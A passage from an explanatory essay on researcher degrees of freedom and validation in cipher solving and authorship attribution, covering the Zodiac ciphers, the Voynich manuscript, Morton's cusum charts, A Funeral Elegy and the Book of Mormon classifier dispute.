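The same calculation applies to Gallup. Five printed letters, each an a or a b, carry 5 bits. The hidden letter they encode needs only about 1.17, which leaves 3.83 bits of redundancy. Each printed letter whose form is doubtful adds one bit of key. If four in every five are doubtful, the key grows faster than the redundancy, and a longer text allows more false messages. If only two in five are doubtful, even a short coherent message would be impressive. The dispute therefore depends on how often people would agree about the letterforms if they sorted them separately, without knowing the message. If they agreed no more often than chance, the type would carry no message, however fluent Gallup's readings were.

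### A name in the Sonnets

In 2009 the literary scholar R. H. Winnick argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name WRIOTHESLEY in his Sonnets. Henry Wriothesley, Earl of Southampton, is a candidate for the young man in the poems. Winnick found three lines that each contain all the letters of the name twice, in scrambled order.

The Sonnets have more than 2,100 lines of about 45 letters each, and Shapiro calculates that chance should produce about as many lines with a double WRIOTHESLEY as Winnick found. Winnick had also checked sonnets by other poets, which served as control texts, and such lines were about as common there.

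Even to find the name once, a searcher has a lot of freedom. There are about 2,100 lines to choose from, 10 billion ways to choose eleven letters from a line, and 40 million orders to put them in. Together these choices come to nearly 70 bits, which would require a message of about 20 letters, but the name has only eleven. The searcher could also have been just as pleased with another nobleman's name.

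Winnick conceded that statistics could not prove his claim but still defended it, arguing that finding a hidden name is like recognising a literary symbol, that the letters are bunched together, and that the three lines are poetically important. Shapiro dismisses these arguments as rationalisations, since nearly any find has some detail that makes it look special. Bunching could have been a fair test if Winnick had defined it beforehand and measured it in the other poets as well, but he introduced it after the main comparison had failed, which added to the liberties he had taken.

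### The Zodiac cipher of 340 symbols

The solution to a real cipher can involve many liberties and still be convincing if the message is long enough. The Zodiac killer murdered five people in the San Francisco Bay area in 1968 and 1969 and sent coded messages to newspapers and police. A teacher and his wife solved a 408-symbol message within a week. A 340-symbol message went unsolved until December 2020, when David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke deciphered it. It begins, "I hope you are having lots of fan".

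The Zodiac killer used 63 symbols for 26 letters, so a common letter could have several symbols. He also split the text into sections, wrote most of it along diagonal steps, and made mistakes. Von zur Gathen's *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* counts all of this as part of the key.

| Part of the key | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which letter each symbol stands for | 26⁶³ | 296.1 |
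| How the text divides into sections | 26,167 | 14.7 |
| The order of letters within sections | 208 | 7.7 |
| Up to 25 wrong, moved or meaningless letters | about 10⁷³ | 244.1 |
| Total | | 562.6 |

He estimated the redundancy at about 3.7 bits per symbol, allowing for the killer's own style and for the missing spaces between words. Dividing 562.6 by 3.7 gives a unicity distance of 152 symbols. The substitution alone gives 80 symbols, which he took as the lower bound. The message is more than twice as long as the upper figure of 152.

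The fourth row shows that a decoding needs much more text when mistakes are allowed. Allowing for 25 irregular letters raises the required length by 66 symbols, nearly as much as the whole substitution alphabet does.

Von zur Gathen described the cipher after seeing the solution, so he may have left out options that the codebreakers would have accepted. Those options would have to add almost 700 bits of freedom to raise the unicity distance to 340, and he had already overestimated several parts of the key. Láng reports in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that many other people tested the solution and got similar results, and that the FBI confirmed it.

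Láng contrasts this with an earlier solution by a well-known historian of cryptography, which covered only the first half of the message. That solution had nearly 100 cipher symbols for about 170 characters, so most symbols appeared too rarely to check. By Shannon's formula, 100 freely assigned symbols need about 133 letters. Allowing errors at the accepted solution's rate would use up nearly all of the remaining 37 characters.

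### The message of thirteen symbols

In April 1970 the killer sent a letter containing the words "My name is" and thirteen symbols. If he used the same kind of cipher as in the 340-symbol message, thirteen is far below even the lower bound of 80 symbols. Assuming a simple substitution instead wouldn't help much, since Shannon expected even fifteen letters to have many solutions of similar probability.

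Some short messages can be deciphered. Shapiro's example is "YB: YRFGRE", which a reader wrote in the margin of Spenser's *Faerie Queene* in the 1590s. Moving each letter twelve places along the 24-letter alphabet gives "LO: LESTER", or Lord Leicester. There are only 24 possible shifts, and Shapiro puts the chance of a false reading at about 1 in 458,000. The Zodiac message has no such restriction on its key.

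Knowing that the answer should be a name rules out many solutions, but not enough to leave only one. The message has eight different symbols, of which three occur twice and one occurs three times. A name fits if it has the same letter wherever a symbol repeats. If two symbols may stand for the same letter, as in the killer's longer messages, about one string in 670,000 would fit at ordinary English letter frequencies. In a list of ten million thirteen-letter names, we'd expect roughly 15 to fit. Allowing for one mistake by the killer raises that number to more than a thousand. These figures are rough because names have their own letter frequencies.

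Using AI to look for the name doesn't solve this problem. A program can generate and check millions of names quickly, but checking more names produces more false matches. A solver who uses biographical details to choose among the names that fit also can't present those details as independent confirmation.

If police had settled on one suspect from physical evidence before anyone compared his name with the symbols, and the name then fitted without any mistakes, the 1 in 670,000 would be strong evidence against him. The same fit means very little if someone found the suspect by searching for names that fit.

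## The Voynich manuscript and the difference between pattern and message

The Voynich manuscript, unlike the Zodiac killer's thirteen symbols, is far longer than the unicity distance of any ordinary cipher. But nobody has found a reading that others can reproduce, so researchers have tried to work out from statistics alone whether the text means anything.

The Voynich manuscript is a book of about 240 parchment pages in a script that appears nowhere else. *Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript* (Timm, 2016) cites carbon dating that places the parchment in the early fifteenth century. The bookseller Wilfrid Voynich bought the book in 1912, and Yale now owns it. *The Voynich manuscript* (Matlach, Janečková and Dostál, 2022) counts 37,919 words, 8,114 of them distinct. Most pages have drawings, which researchers use to divide the book into five sections: Herbal, Astrological, Biological,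 Pharmacological and Recipes. Transcribers use Latin letters only as labels for the characters, so common words are written as "chedy" or "daiin".

### Newbold's microscopic strokes

In 1921 William Romaine Newbold, a philosophy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, announced that the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon had written the book in cipher. Newbold believed that each visible character consisted of tiny shorthand signs, and he counted thirty in one character. He turned the signs into letters, replaced pairs of letters with any of several equivalents, and rearranged the results into Latin.

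Manly (1931), in *Roger Bacon and the Voynich MS*, argued that the signs were cracks in the thick pigment, which had broken up on the rough vellum as it dried. Several experts on old handwriting agreed. Newbold had admitted that he often found it "impossible to read the same text twice in exactly the same way".

The rearranging would have ruined the method even if the signs had been real. Newbold used a similar system on ordinary Latin texts, rearranging letters in blocks of 55 or 110, and got three different messages from one passage. William Friedman needed about fifteen minutes to get "Paris is lured into loving vestals" out of a sequence in Newbold's book. Newbold also found a message in a string of garbled letters from a book printed in 1542, about 250 years after Bacon's death. The string was apparently a misreading of some Greek letters, so it served as an accidental control text.

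### Words that cluster by section

Later researchers mostly stopped trying to read the manuscript and measured its text instead. Its word frequencies follow *Zipf's law*, a pattern found in natural languages in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. But very short and very long words are rare, and the word order is unusually loose.

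Montemurro and Zanette (2013), in *Keywords and Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, looked at how words are spread through the book. In a meaningful text, words tied to a subject bunch together where the author discusses it, while words like "the" appear everywhere. The researchers divided the text into equal parts and calculated

I = Σ p(w) · [H₀(w) − H(w)]

Here p(w) is the share of the text made up of word w, H(w) is the entropy of the word's distribution over the parts of the book, and H₀(w) is the average entropy after shuffling all the words in the book. Suppose a word occurs eight times in a long book with four parts, always in the same part. Its entropy is 0. Shuffling would scatter the eight occurrences and give an average entropy of about 1.7 bits, so the word contributes about 1.7 bits multiplied by p(w).

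Montemurro and Zanette varied the size of the parts to find the size that gave the most information. They compared the manuscript with Augustine's *Confessions* in Latin, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a Chinese history, a Fortran program and yeast DNA, all cut to the same length. Information peaked at parts of roughly 600 to 800 words in the three natural-language texts and at 807 words in the manuscript. The program and the DNA peaked at clearly different sizes. At its peak, the manuscript carried slightly more information per word than Darwin's book and much less than the Chinese text.

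They also found that the Herbal and Pharmacological sections, which both have many drawings of plants, had the most similar vocabulary. They concluded that the evidence supported "the presence of a genuine message inside the book".

The test does rule out a text whose vocabulary stays the same from beginning to end, because shuffled versions didn't show the clustering. But the comparison didn't include nonsense written by a person, whose habits might change over months of work. The match with the drawings also has another possible explanation. In the 1970s the codebreaker Prescott Currier noticed that the text comes in two varieties, now called A and B. According to Timm's page lists, all of the Pharmacological section and most of the Herbal section are in variety A. The two sections could have similar vocabularies because they share a subject, because one scribe wrote both, or because they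 date from about the same time.

### How to write nonsense that looks like language

In 2004 Rugg, a researcher at Keele University in England, showed how a hoaxer could have produced text like the Voynich manuscript's with sixteenth-century cryptographic techniques. *The “table and grille” methode* (2016) describes the procedure. The hoaxer fills a table with short meaningless blocks of letters, lays a card with three holes over it, and writes down the letters that show through. The hoaxer then moves the card to get the next word.

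The table controls where syllables appear in a word. Rugg (2010) points out that "qo" always comes before "chek" when a word contains both, and that "dy" is never in the middle of a word. Choosing syllables at random would break such rules, but a table can preserve them by reserving some columns for beginnings and others for endings.

Rugg compared the shapes of the words his table method produced with those in the manuscript. The result undermines the argument that the text is too complex for a hoax, but it doesn't show that anyone used a table. Andreas Schinner, another Voynich researcher, objected that the method as then investigated left some of the text's statistics unexplained, according to *Has Gordon Rugg solved the mystery of the Voynich manuscript text* (2016). Montemurro and Zanette complained that nobody had given quantitative evidence that the method could reproduce those statistics.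 The sixteenth-century techniques are at least several decades younger than the parchment, although a hoaxer could have used old parchment or thought of a similar method earlier.

Timm proposed a method that needs no equipment, in which the scribe looks back at a word already on the page and copies it with a small change, such as adding or replacing a character. On one page, for instance, "chor" is followed four lines later by "ytchor" and on the next line by "qotchor".

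To test whether this was typical, Timm counted how often nearby words were identical or differed by one character. The table gives his figures for adjacent words.

| Text | Identical | One character different |
|---|---|---|
| Voynich manuscript | 0.96% | 2.82% |
| Quran, in Arabic | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Medieval English plays | 0.04% | 1.22% |
| Virgil's *Aeneid*, in Latin | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| German book on animals | 0.01% | 0.33% |

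The Voynich manuscript repeats words back to back at least twenty times as often as any of the other texts. The evidence from similar words is weaker. When Timm compared each word with the word in the same position two lines above, 2.29 per cent of the pairs in the manuscript differed by one character, compared with 2.07 per cent in the English plays.

Timm concluded that the text is incompatible with natural language. His figures are good evidence against ordinary prose or verse in an unfamiliar alphabet, because changing the alphabet would not make a writer repeat words. But they don't rule out a more complicated cipher, which could turn different words into similar ones.

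Montemurro and Zanette found that words concentrated in the same sections tend to look alike, as "chol" and "chor" do, and took this as a sign that a word's spelling reflects its meaning. Copying would also produce this resemblance, even if the words had no meaning. If the scribe mostly copied from recent pages, a word used early in a section would have many variants there and few elsewhere.

Timm and Schinner later turned the method into a computer program and argued that copying explains both the small-scale and large-scale features of the manuscript. In a forum discussion with Torsten (2019), another user noted that the program's published text was meant to imitate the Recipes section. Imitating one section can show that copying produces similar words close together, but not that it makes the vocabulary of five sections differ as it does in the manuscript.

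### Nonsense written by volunteers

In *Gibberish after all*, Gaskell and Bowern (2022) tested what people write when they have no rules to follow. They asked 42 volunteers, mostly Yale students, to fill up to three pages with a meaningless "language" that would look real to a stranger. They compared the volunteers' texts with 75 meaningful texts and five versions of the manuscript on 42 measures, such as how predictable the letters are and how often words repeat.

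The manuscript plausibly resembled the nonsense on 41 measures and the meaningful texts on 38. A classifier placed all five versions closer to nonsense, but with low confidence. The difference between 41 and 38 is weak evidence, because the volunteers' nonsense varied widely, which made it easier to resemble. Gaskell and Bowern also required an overlap of only 5 per cent to count a resemblance as plausible.

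The experiment is much better evidence against the old argument that the text is too orderly to be meaningless. Some of the nonsense fitted Zipf's law. One volunteer labelled a drawing "pitshol" and kept using the word in the paragraphs around it, so it looked like a topic word although it meant nothing. Many volunteers also said they had reused and altered their own earlier words, much as Timm proposed.

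Some of the volunteers had studied the manuscript's statistics and might have imitated them, but leaving out the researchers' own samples made no difference, and the better-informed class differed little from the other. The short length of the samples is a more serious limitation. Gaskell and Bowern measured excerpts of 200 words, while Montemurro and Zanette's effect is strongest at about 800 words and extends over whole sections. Gaskell and Bowern therefore accept that the topic words still seriously challenge the hoax theory.

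### A cipher that produces the same oddities

An enciphered language can also look like nonsense. Letters in the manuscript are unusually easy to predict from the letters before them, which some researchers took as a sign of gibberish. A companion paper, *Enciphered after all* (Bowern and Gaskell, 2022), applied 22 alterations to texts in several languages and found that replacing single letters with pairs made Latin just as predictable.

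None of the alterations matched the manuscript on every measure, and some of those that came closest destroyed information. Merging all the consonants made in the same part of the mouth, for example, would leave even the intended reader unsure of the message. Bowern and Gaskell also warned that it would be circular to choose alterations because their output resembles the manuscript and then cite the resemblance as evidence that its author used them.

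In 2025 the science journalist Michael Greshko published a reversible cipher called the Naibbe cipher, after a card game known in Italy in 1377. As The Art Newspaper (2026) explains, the writer splits a Latin or Italian text at random into chunks of one or two letters, then uses six substitution tables to turn each chunk into a word that looks like those in the Voynich manuscript. The writer draws cards to choose the table, so the same letter can be encoded in several ways.

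Greshko compared the enciphered words with portions of the manuscript and found similar structures, lengths and frequencies. The cipher therefore shows that words this strange can conceal readable Latin, but not that the manuscript's words do. Greshko says in The Wild Hunt's *Reading the Unreadable Voynich* that he does not assert that the manuscript "even is a ciphertext".

The cipher also shows that a text's message can be unrelated to the pattern taken as evidence for it. In a Naibbe text, each "word" stands for only one or two letters. A chapter on plants would use the Latin for "root" more often than a chapter on stars, but the frequencies of single letters and pairs would differ much less between the two. If the manuscript used a cipher like this, Montemurro and Zanette's topic words would probably need another cause, such as a scribe who changed the tables between sections. They could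 still be right that the book contains a message, even if the clustering they measured had nothing to do with it.

### What a rejected null hypothesis leaves standing

Each of these tests rejects only the explanation it was designed to reject. The next table shows what to expect from several ways of producing the text, based on how each one works.

| Source of the text | Rigid word structure | Near-copies side by side | Vocabulary that changes by section |
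|---|---|---|---|
| The manuscript's own words, shuffled | yes | only by chance | no |
| Table and grille | yes | only by chance, or through small moves of the card | if the hoaxer changes tables |
| Copying with small changes | yes | yes | if the scribe copies from recent pages |
| Ordinary language in a new alphabet | no | rarely | yes |
| Naibbe cipher | yes | only by chance | if the writer changes tables |

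Montemurro and Zanette's shuffling test eliminates the first row. This is a modest result, because nobody believes that a medieval scribe wrote a book and then shuffled its words.

Some invented figures show how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. Suppose vocabulary clusters as the manuscript's does in 90 per cent of meaningful books, 60 per cent of books written by copying and one in 1,000 shuffled books. The clustering then favours a meaningful book over a shuffled one by 900 to 1, but over a copied one by only 1.5 to 1. Collecting more shuffled texts would make the first ratio more precise but wouldn't change the second.

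The choice of meaningful texts for comparison also matters. In *Probing the statistical properties of unknown texts* (2013), Amancio and colleagues used versions of the New Testament as their standard for natural language and did not consider encryption. They acknowledged that a text in an unusual style could be mistaken for one in another language if the comparison texts were not representative.

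Gaskell and Bowern argue that the right null hypothesis for the Voynich manuscript is nonsense written by a person, not random noise. This is a clear improvement, but there is no agreed sample of such nonsense. Yale students writing three pages in Latin letters may be a poor guide to a fifteenth-century scribe filling a book in an invented script. Odd reasoning by language models presents the same problem. Gaskell and Bowern also say the author may have hidden a short message in a large amount of filler. The book as a whole could then resemble nonsense on every measure and still contain a message.

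Whether the Voynich manuscript contains a message is still an open question. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) uses language models to argue that someone assembled the text from recurring units. Finding such units doesn't show which theory is right, because Rugg's table, Timm's copying and Greshko's cipher all produce them.

A more informative test would compare several explanations using texts as long as the manuscript. Some volunteers would write nonsense for weeks, with breaks between sections, while others enciphered herbals and astrological texts of the same length by hand. Beforehand, the researchers would choose their measures and check that these could distinguish nonsense from cipher in texts of known origin.

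## Disputed authorship tests: cusum charts, A Funeral Elegy and the Book of Mormon

The Voynich researchers had few texts of known origin to test their measures on, but people who study disputed authorship have thousands, because most books have undisputed authors. They use *stylometry*, which means inferring authorship from habits that can be counted, such as sentence length or the rate of common words like "the" and "of". Writers seldom notice these habits, so people who use stylometry are looking for a signal that the writer did not mean to send.

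A writer's subject, genre, age and editors also affect how often common words appear, so a test has to separate these effects from a change of author. Its users can check whether it does by running it on texts whose authors they already know.

### Two curves on one chart

From about 1990, defence lawyers in Britain and Ireland used a method devised by Andrew Morton, a Scottish clergyman, to argue that police officers had altered their clients' confessions. *Forensic Stylometry* (Holmes and Tweedie, 1995) lists the London appeal of Tommy McCrossen in July 1991, the trials of Frank Beck in Leicester and Vincent Connell in Dublin later that year, and the Irish government's pardon of Nicky Kelly in 1992. The method was vital in persuading the judges that McCrossen's conviction was wrong.

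Morton claimed that people keep to the same rate of certain kinds of words in everything they say or write. The words might be those with two or three letters, or those that begin with a vowel. Let w_r be the number of words in sentence r, and x_r the number of habit words in it. The method plots two cumulative sums, or *cusums*:

c_i = Σ (w_r − w̄), summed from r = 1 to i

h_i = Σ (x_r − x̄), summed from r = 1 to i

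Here w̄ and x̄ are the averages per sentence over the whole text. If habit words make up the same share of every sentence, the two curves have the same shape. Morton took a gap between them as a sign of a second author.

Suppose a police officer invented the last three sentences of a six-sentence confession. Short words are 60 per cent of the words in the suspect's sentences and 40 per cent of those in the officer's.

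| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Short words | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Sentence curve, c | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Habit curve, h | −4 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Gap, with h doubled | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Gap, with h as it is | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

To compare the curves, the analyst has to put them on the same scale. Short words make up half of this text, so the natural choice is to double the habit curve. The gap between the curves then peaks after the third sentence, where the officer took over. But Morton scaled the curves by the ratio of their ranges (highest point minus lowest). Both ranges are 10 here, so the habit curve stays as it is and the gap peaks one sentence too late.

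Morton also recommended drawing the habit curve on transparent film and sliding it over the sentence curve to see where the two matched. If we slide the undoubled curve down by seven, it stays within three words of the sentence curve for the first five sentences and misses only the sixth. An expert could then tell a court that the officer had added a single sentence.

No statistical measure decided whether a gap was large enough to matter. Morton's rule was that a habit is consistent if the widest gap between the curves is smaller than the steps within them. Hardcastle, who assessed the method in a forensic science journal in 1993, objected that the longest sentence in the text usually sets that allowance. The curves also wander more in some places than in others. If sentence lengths vary independently with variance σ², the variance of c_i in a text of n sentences is

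i · (1 − i/n) · σ²

In a text of 100 sentences, the variance is 4.75σ² after five sentences and 25σ² after fifty. Wide gaps are therefore most likely near the middle, even when one person wrote the whole text.

Jane Austen's unfinished novel *Sanditon*, which another writer completed, shows how much cusum results depended on the analyst's judgment. Morton and a colleague charted fifty sentences, the first 23 by Austen, and called the discrepancy at the change of author "irreconcilable". Holmes and Tweedie redrew the chart and found other gaps that an analyst could equally have called significant. When they charted Austen's 23 sentences alone, Morton's own rule indicated a change of author partway through. Morton's chart used a larger vertical scale, which made the gaps in Austen's part look smaller.

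The scale could change between charts in the same case. An analysis of taped telephone calls, supposedly between members of the British royal family and others, found "significant divergences" for the Prince and Princess of Wales but not for Camilla Parker-Bowles, whose chart had a vertical scale compressed to about half that of the other two. Morton and a colleague also left out different sentences when they analysed the same text separately. The choices of scale and of which sentences to omit are researcher degrees of freedom, like the choice of names in the Genesis experiment, and here the analyst usually knew which answer the client wanted.

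### Cusum on texts of known authorship

Several critics ran the method on texts whose authors they knew. David Canter, a psychologist, replaced judgement by eye with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two curves rank the sentences in the same order. He analysed more than a hundred charts and counted any correlation below 0.9 as a sign of mixed authorship. De Haan and Schils simulated texts in which the habit rate changed at a known point. Hilton and Holmes joined passages from different books. The table gives the results as Holmes and Tweedie report them in their review. Holmes also worked on one of the tests.

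| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canter, correlation | One author | 48% wrongly classed as mixed |
| Canter, correlation | Several authors | 65% wrongly classed as single |
| Canter, correlation | Uncontested personal statements | 29% wrongly classed as mixed |
| De Haan and Schils | Simulated change of habit | Located in 13 and 15 runs out of 100 |
| Hilton and Holmes, by eye | Novels by Ian Fleming and Kingsley Amis | 5 of 18 correct |
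| Hilton and Holmes, weighted cusum | The same novels | 8 of 18 correct |
| Hilton and Holmes, weighted cusum | *Federalist* essays | 14 of 30 correct |

Canter's test classed 48 per cent of the single-author texts as mixed, but only 35 per cent of the texts that were mixed. A verdict of mixed authorship was therefore weak evidence of a single author. Canter also gave the charts to an assistant who was sympathetic to Morton's claims but did not know where the charts came from. The assistant judged between 62 and 68 per cent of each group to be mixed, whether the texts had one author or several.

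The *weighted cusum* in the last two rows was an attempt to rescue the idea by removing the scaling and the film. It plots a single curve,

S_i = Σ (x_r − p · w_r), summed from r = 1 to i

where p is the share of habit words in the whole text. For the invented confession, the values are 1, 3, 6, 5, 3 and 0, which peak exactly where the officer took over. The analyst can then compare the two parts with an ordinary significance test. But Hilton and Holmes got only slightly better results this way than by eye. The weighted test failed to detect the second author of *Sanditon*. When they joined pairs of complete Austen novels, it recognised a single author only half the time, although larger samples should have made a consistent habit easier to measure.

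Better statistics could not fix cusum because the habits it relied on were not consistent. In Sanford, Aked and colleagues (1994), *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*, students watched a short video and described it once in writing and once in speech. Four of the five habits the researchers measured differed significantly between writing and speech. This matters for confessions because Morton's side compared interviews with letters. The researchers also found that the habits varied as much within one person as between people.

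Sanford and colleagues then built 25-sentence texts by inserting ten sentences from one source into fifteen from another. The two sources had the same author in some texts and different authors in others, and within each group their habit rates were either close or far apart. The curves separated more when the rates were far apart, but whether the authors differed had no significant effect. So a cusum chart can show a change in the rate of short words, but a court can't use it to determine whether a police officer caused the change.

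Hardcastle concluded that the method was neither objective nor reliable for texts of forensic interest. Farringdon (1996), a supporter, still presented it in *Analysing for Authorship* as an objective test that works across time and genre.

### A poem signed W. S.

*A Funeral Elegy* is a 578-line poem in memory of a murdered Devon gentleman, printed in 1612 under the initials "W. S." The American scholar Donald Foster proposed in 1989 that Shakespeare might have written it, and by 1996 he was confident enough to claim publicly that Shakespeare had. The initials matched, and the publisher had also brought out Shakespeare's Sonnets. Foster found that the poem shared rare words with Shakespeare's late plays, along with grammatical habits such as using "who" for things as well as people. Several American editions of Shakespeare added the poem. Also in 1996, Foster correctly named the journalist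 Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*.

Many readers thought the *Elegy* too dull to be Shakespeare's. Foster (2002) recalls in *An elegy to the error* that critics also proposed other authors, and that these attributions failed because they were wrong. Each failure made Shakespeare look like a stronger candidate, but ruling out a few named rivals did not rule out everyone else who was writing verse in 1612.

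Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, who ran a project in California on Shakespeare's authorship, tested instead whether Shakespeare could be ruled out. They measured the range of his undisputed work on each of many writing habits and counted how often the *Elegy* fell outside it. They compared this to Cinderella's slipper, which rules out anyone whose foot is much too big but doesn't prove that a foot that fits is Cinderella's. In 1997 they reported that the poem failed too many of these tests to be plausibly Shakespeare's.

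Failing an occasional test is weak evidence against Shakespeare's authorship. If each of thirty tests wrongly rejects his work 5 per cent of the time, a poem he wrote will fail one or two on average. An elegy may also differ in style from a play or a sonnet. Foster disputed the tests, and the two sides argued in print for several years. In 2001 Elliott and Valenza compared the poem with the work of John Ford, the playwright best known for *'Tis Pity She's a Whore*, and found it a much closer match than Shakespeare's.

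A translator provided the evidence that changed Foster's mind. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader*, a French publisher of Shakespeare assigned the poem to Gilles Monsarrat, a professor at the University of Burgundy. While translating it, Monsarrat became convinced that its ideas and stylistic tricks were Ford's, and he published his case in May 2002. The British scholar Brian Vickers was about to publish a book that also argued for Ford. On 12 June, Foster announced his change of mind on a Shakespeare mailing list. Kathman (2002), in *Don Foster and the Funeral Elegy, 2002*, agreed that Ford was the more likely author, although he had long defended Foster's theory and still defended Foster's methods.

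Like Foster's, Monsarrat's case rested on resemblances. It was stronger because it compared the poem with the work of both Shakespeare and Ford, and because Elliott and Valenza had already reached a similar answer by counting other features. Foster's evidence could mislead even if it was accurate. If Ford used "who" for things as often as Shakespeare did, the habit might distinguish the *Elegy* from most verse of the period without favouring Shakespeare over Ford. A trial in which Foster sorted unlabelled passages by Shakespeare and Ford, before anyone had suggested Ford for the *Elegy*, would have exposed the problem.

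### A classifier that has to choose

Readers who consider one suspect at a time can conclude that nobody fits, but many computer programs have to pick someone. A *closed candidate set* is a list of possible authors from which a method must choose, while an *open* one also allows the answer "none of these". *Bootstrapping Delta*, which proposes a safeguard for cases where no candidate fits, gives *Wuthering Heights* as an example. It is Emily Brontë's only novel, so there is no other novel of hers to compare it with. A program that ranks candidates will still put someone first, perhaps one of her sisters.

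This became the central issue in a dispute over the Book of Mormon. Joseph Smith published the book in 1830 as his translation of an ancient American record. Some critics believe that Sidney Rigdon, a preacher who became a leader in Smith's church, adapted it from a lost novel by Solomon Spalding, who died in 1816. *Reassessing Authorship of the Book of Mormon* (Jockers, Witten and Criddle, 2008) tested this theory on all 239 chapters.

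They gave their program 217 samples by seven "authors". Four were Rigdon, Spalding and two of Smith's associates, Oliver Cowdery and Parley Pratt. The fifth combined the biblical books of Isaiah and Malachi, which the Book of Mormon quotes at length. The poets Longfellow and Joel Barlow served as controls. The researchers left out Smith because scribes had written most of his papers and too little of the rest seemed reliably his.

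The program used a method called *nearest shrunken centroids*, which statisticians had developed for classifying tumours. It calculates each author's average rate for 110 common words, then moves those averages towards the overall average so that small quirks count for less. It assigns each chapter to the author with the nearest adjusted average. If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, the probability for author k is

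P(k) = exp(−D_k / 2) / Σ exp(−D_j / 2), summed over every listed author j

where D_k is the squared distance from the chapter to that author's average, with each word's rate measured against its usual variation.

Only the differences between distances affect this probability. Suppose a chapter lies at a squared distance of 100 from Rigdon and 120 from Spalding, the only two candidates. Rigdon's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. If the distances are 1,000 and 1,020, his probability is the same, although the chapter now resembles neither man's writing.

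The program ranked Rigdon or Spalding first for 57 per cent of the chapters. Jockers and colleagues took this as strong support for the theory and thought Rigdon had probably created the 1830 text.

The researchers did include some checks. The program recognised 20 of the 21 chapters copied from Isaiah or Malachi, and it assigned only two chapters to Longfellow and none to Barlow. The researchers described this as an error rate of 0.8 per cent. But that figure counts only chapters wrongly assigned to one of the two poets, so it would miss a chapter wrongly assigned to Rigdon. The biblical results give a better idea of how common such mistakes were. About 15 per cent of the chapters have a known connection to Isaiah or Malachi, and the program assigned 28 per cent to them.

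### Adding "none of these"

Schaalje, Fields and colleagues (2011), in *Extended nearest shrunken centroid classification*, tried the closed method on 51 *Federalist* papers that the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote in the 1780s. They left Hamilton off the list of candidates, which included only Smith, Rigdon, Spalding, Cowdery and Pratt. The program assigned 28 of the essays to Rigdon, 12 to Pratt and 11 to Cowdery, with probabilities as high as 0.9999.

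They then added an unobserved author whose habits were barely consistent with the text being tested. In the simplified example above, if the 110 words varied independently, a chapter's squared distance from its own author's average would be about 110, and it would exceed 135 only about one time in twenty. We can therefore place the unobserved author at 135. Rigdon is still by far the most likely author if his squared distance is 100, but at 1,000, "none of these" is more likely.

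According to the passages reprinted in Mormon Heretic's *Debunking the Jockers Study* (2011), the open method assigned 49 of Hamilton's 51 essays to an unobserved author and the other two to Rigdon. When the researchers trained it on 25 of the essays, it assigned the remaining 26 to Hamilton. The next table compares the two teams' results for the Book of Mormon.

| Author | Closed set, Jockers and colleagues | Open set, Schaalje and colleagues |
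|---|---|---|
| Rigdon | 37% | 7% |
| Isaiah–Malachi | 28% | 15% |
| Spalding | 20% | 1% |
| Cowdery | 9% | 1% |
| Pratt | 5% | none |
| Longfellow | 1% | none |
| Smith | not on the list | 3% |
| None of the listed authors | not an option | 73% |

Jockers and colleagues also used an older method called *delta* and reported that the two methods often agreed. Schaalje and colleagues replied that a delta score means little unless it passes a threshold. Only 16 of the 239 chapters passed it, and delta had assigned 14 of those to Isaiah and Malachi.

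Each side had a stake in the answer. Three of the four critics worked at Brigham Young University, which belongs to Smith's church, and a commenter on Mormon Heretic's page calls Criddle a prominent advocate of the Spalding–Rigdon theory. But the Hamilton test doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the Book of Mormon, and any reader with the texts can repeat it.

In a reply quoted by the same commenter, Jockers said that the study was only meant to find the most likely author among the listed suspects, and that its conclusion had included the caveat that the real author might not be one of them. He accepted the open method as a useful innovation but not as a refutation. The paper did include a caveat that not every possible author had been considered. However, its conclusion that Rigdon probably created the book goes well beyond a ranking of suspects.

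Jockers's later paper, *Testing Authorship in the Personal Writings of Joseph Smith Using NSC Classification*, shows the same weakness. He ran the closed method on 96 documents that scribes had written for Smith. It assigned seven to Spalding, who was dead by then, three to Isaiah and Malachi, and three to the two poets, for a total of 13 clear errors. Jockers noted a "curious stylistic affinity" with Spalding, but the method has to name one of its candidates, so it will pick Spalding whenever his prose is the closest match available, even for documents written after his death.

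The open method can also miss an author whose writing is on the list. Schaalje and colleagues tried it on 95 revelations attributed to Rigdon and his wife, dating from decades after he had left Smith's church. The list included samples of Rigdon's earlier writing, yet the method assigned most of the revelations to unobserved authors. A further correction for text length brought some back to Rigdon but gave others to Smith, who had died about twenty years before they were written. The method also recognised only 17 of 20 chapters copied from the Bible.

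"None of these" can therefore mean that a listed author was writing in an unfamiliar style. The commenter on Mormon Heretic's page made this objection about the Book of Mormon, which imitates the English of the King James Bible, unlike the samples from Rigdon and the others. The 73 per cent figure undermines the 2008 attribution, but it can't show that Rigdon had no part in the book. To learn more, researchers would need to check whether a program can match nineteenth-century authors' ordinary prose to their imitation scripture.

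### Hiding the answers

Jockers and colleagues measured their program's errors on texts of known authorship. They held back some samples, trained the program on the rest, and checked whether it assigned the held-back samples correctly. Jockers later gave the error rate as 8.8 per cent. The right author was always on the list of candidates in this check, so the rate doesn't apply to texts by anyone else, which a closed method always gets wrong because it must choose a name from the list.

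*Blind validation* means running the whole procedure on texts whose authors the organisers know but the analyst does not. The trial texts need to resemble the disputed one in length and genre, and some should be by people who are not on the list of candidates. The resulting error rates show how often the method names the wrong person, how often it names someone when it should name nobody, and how often it misses a listed author.

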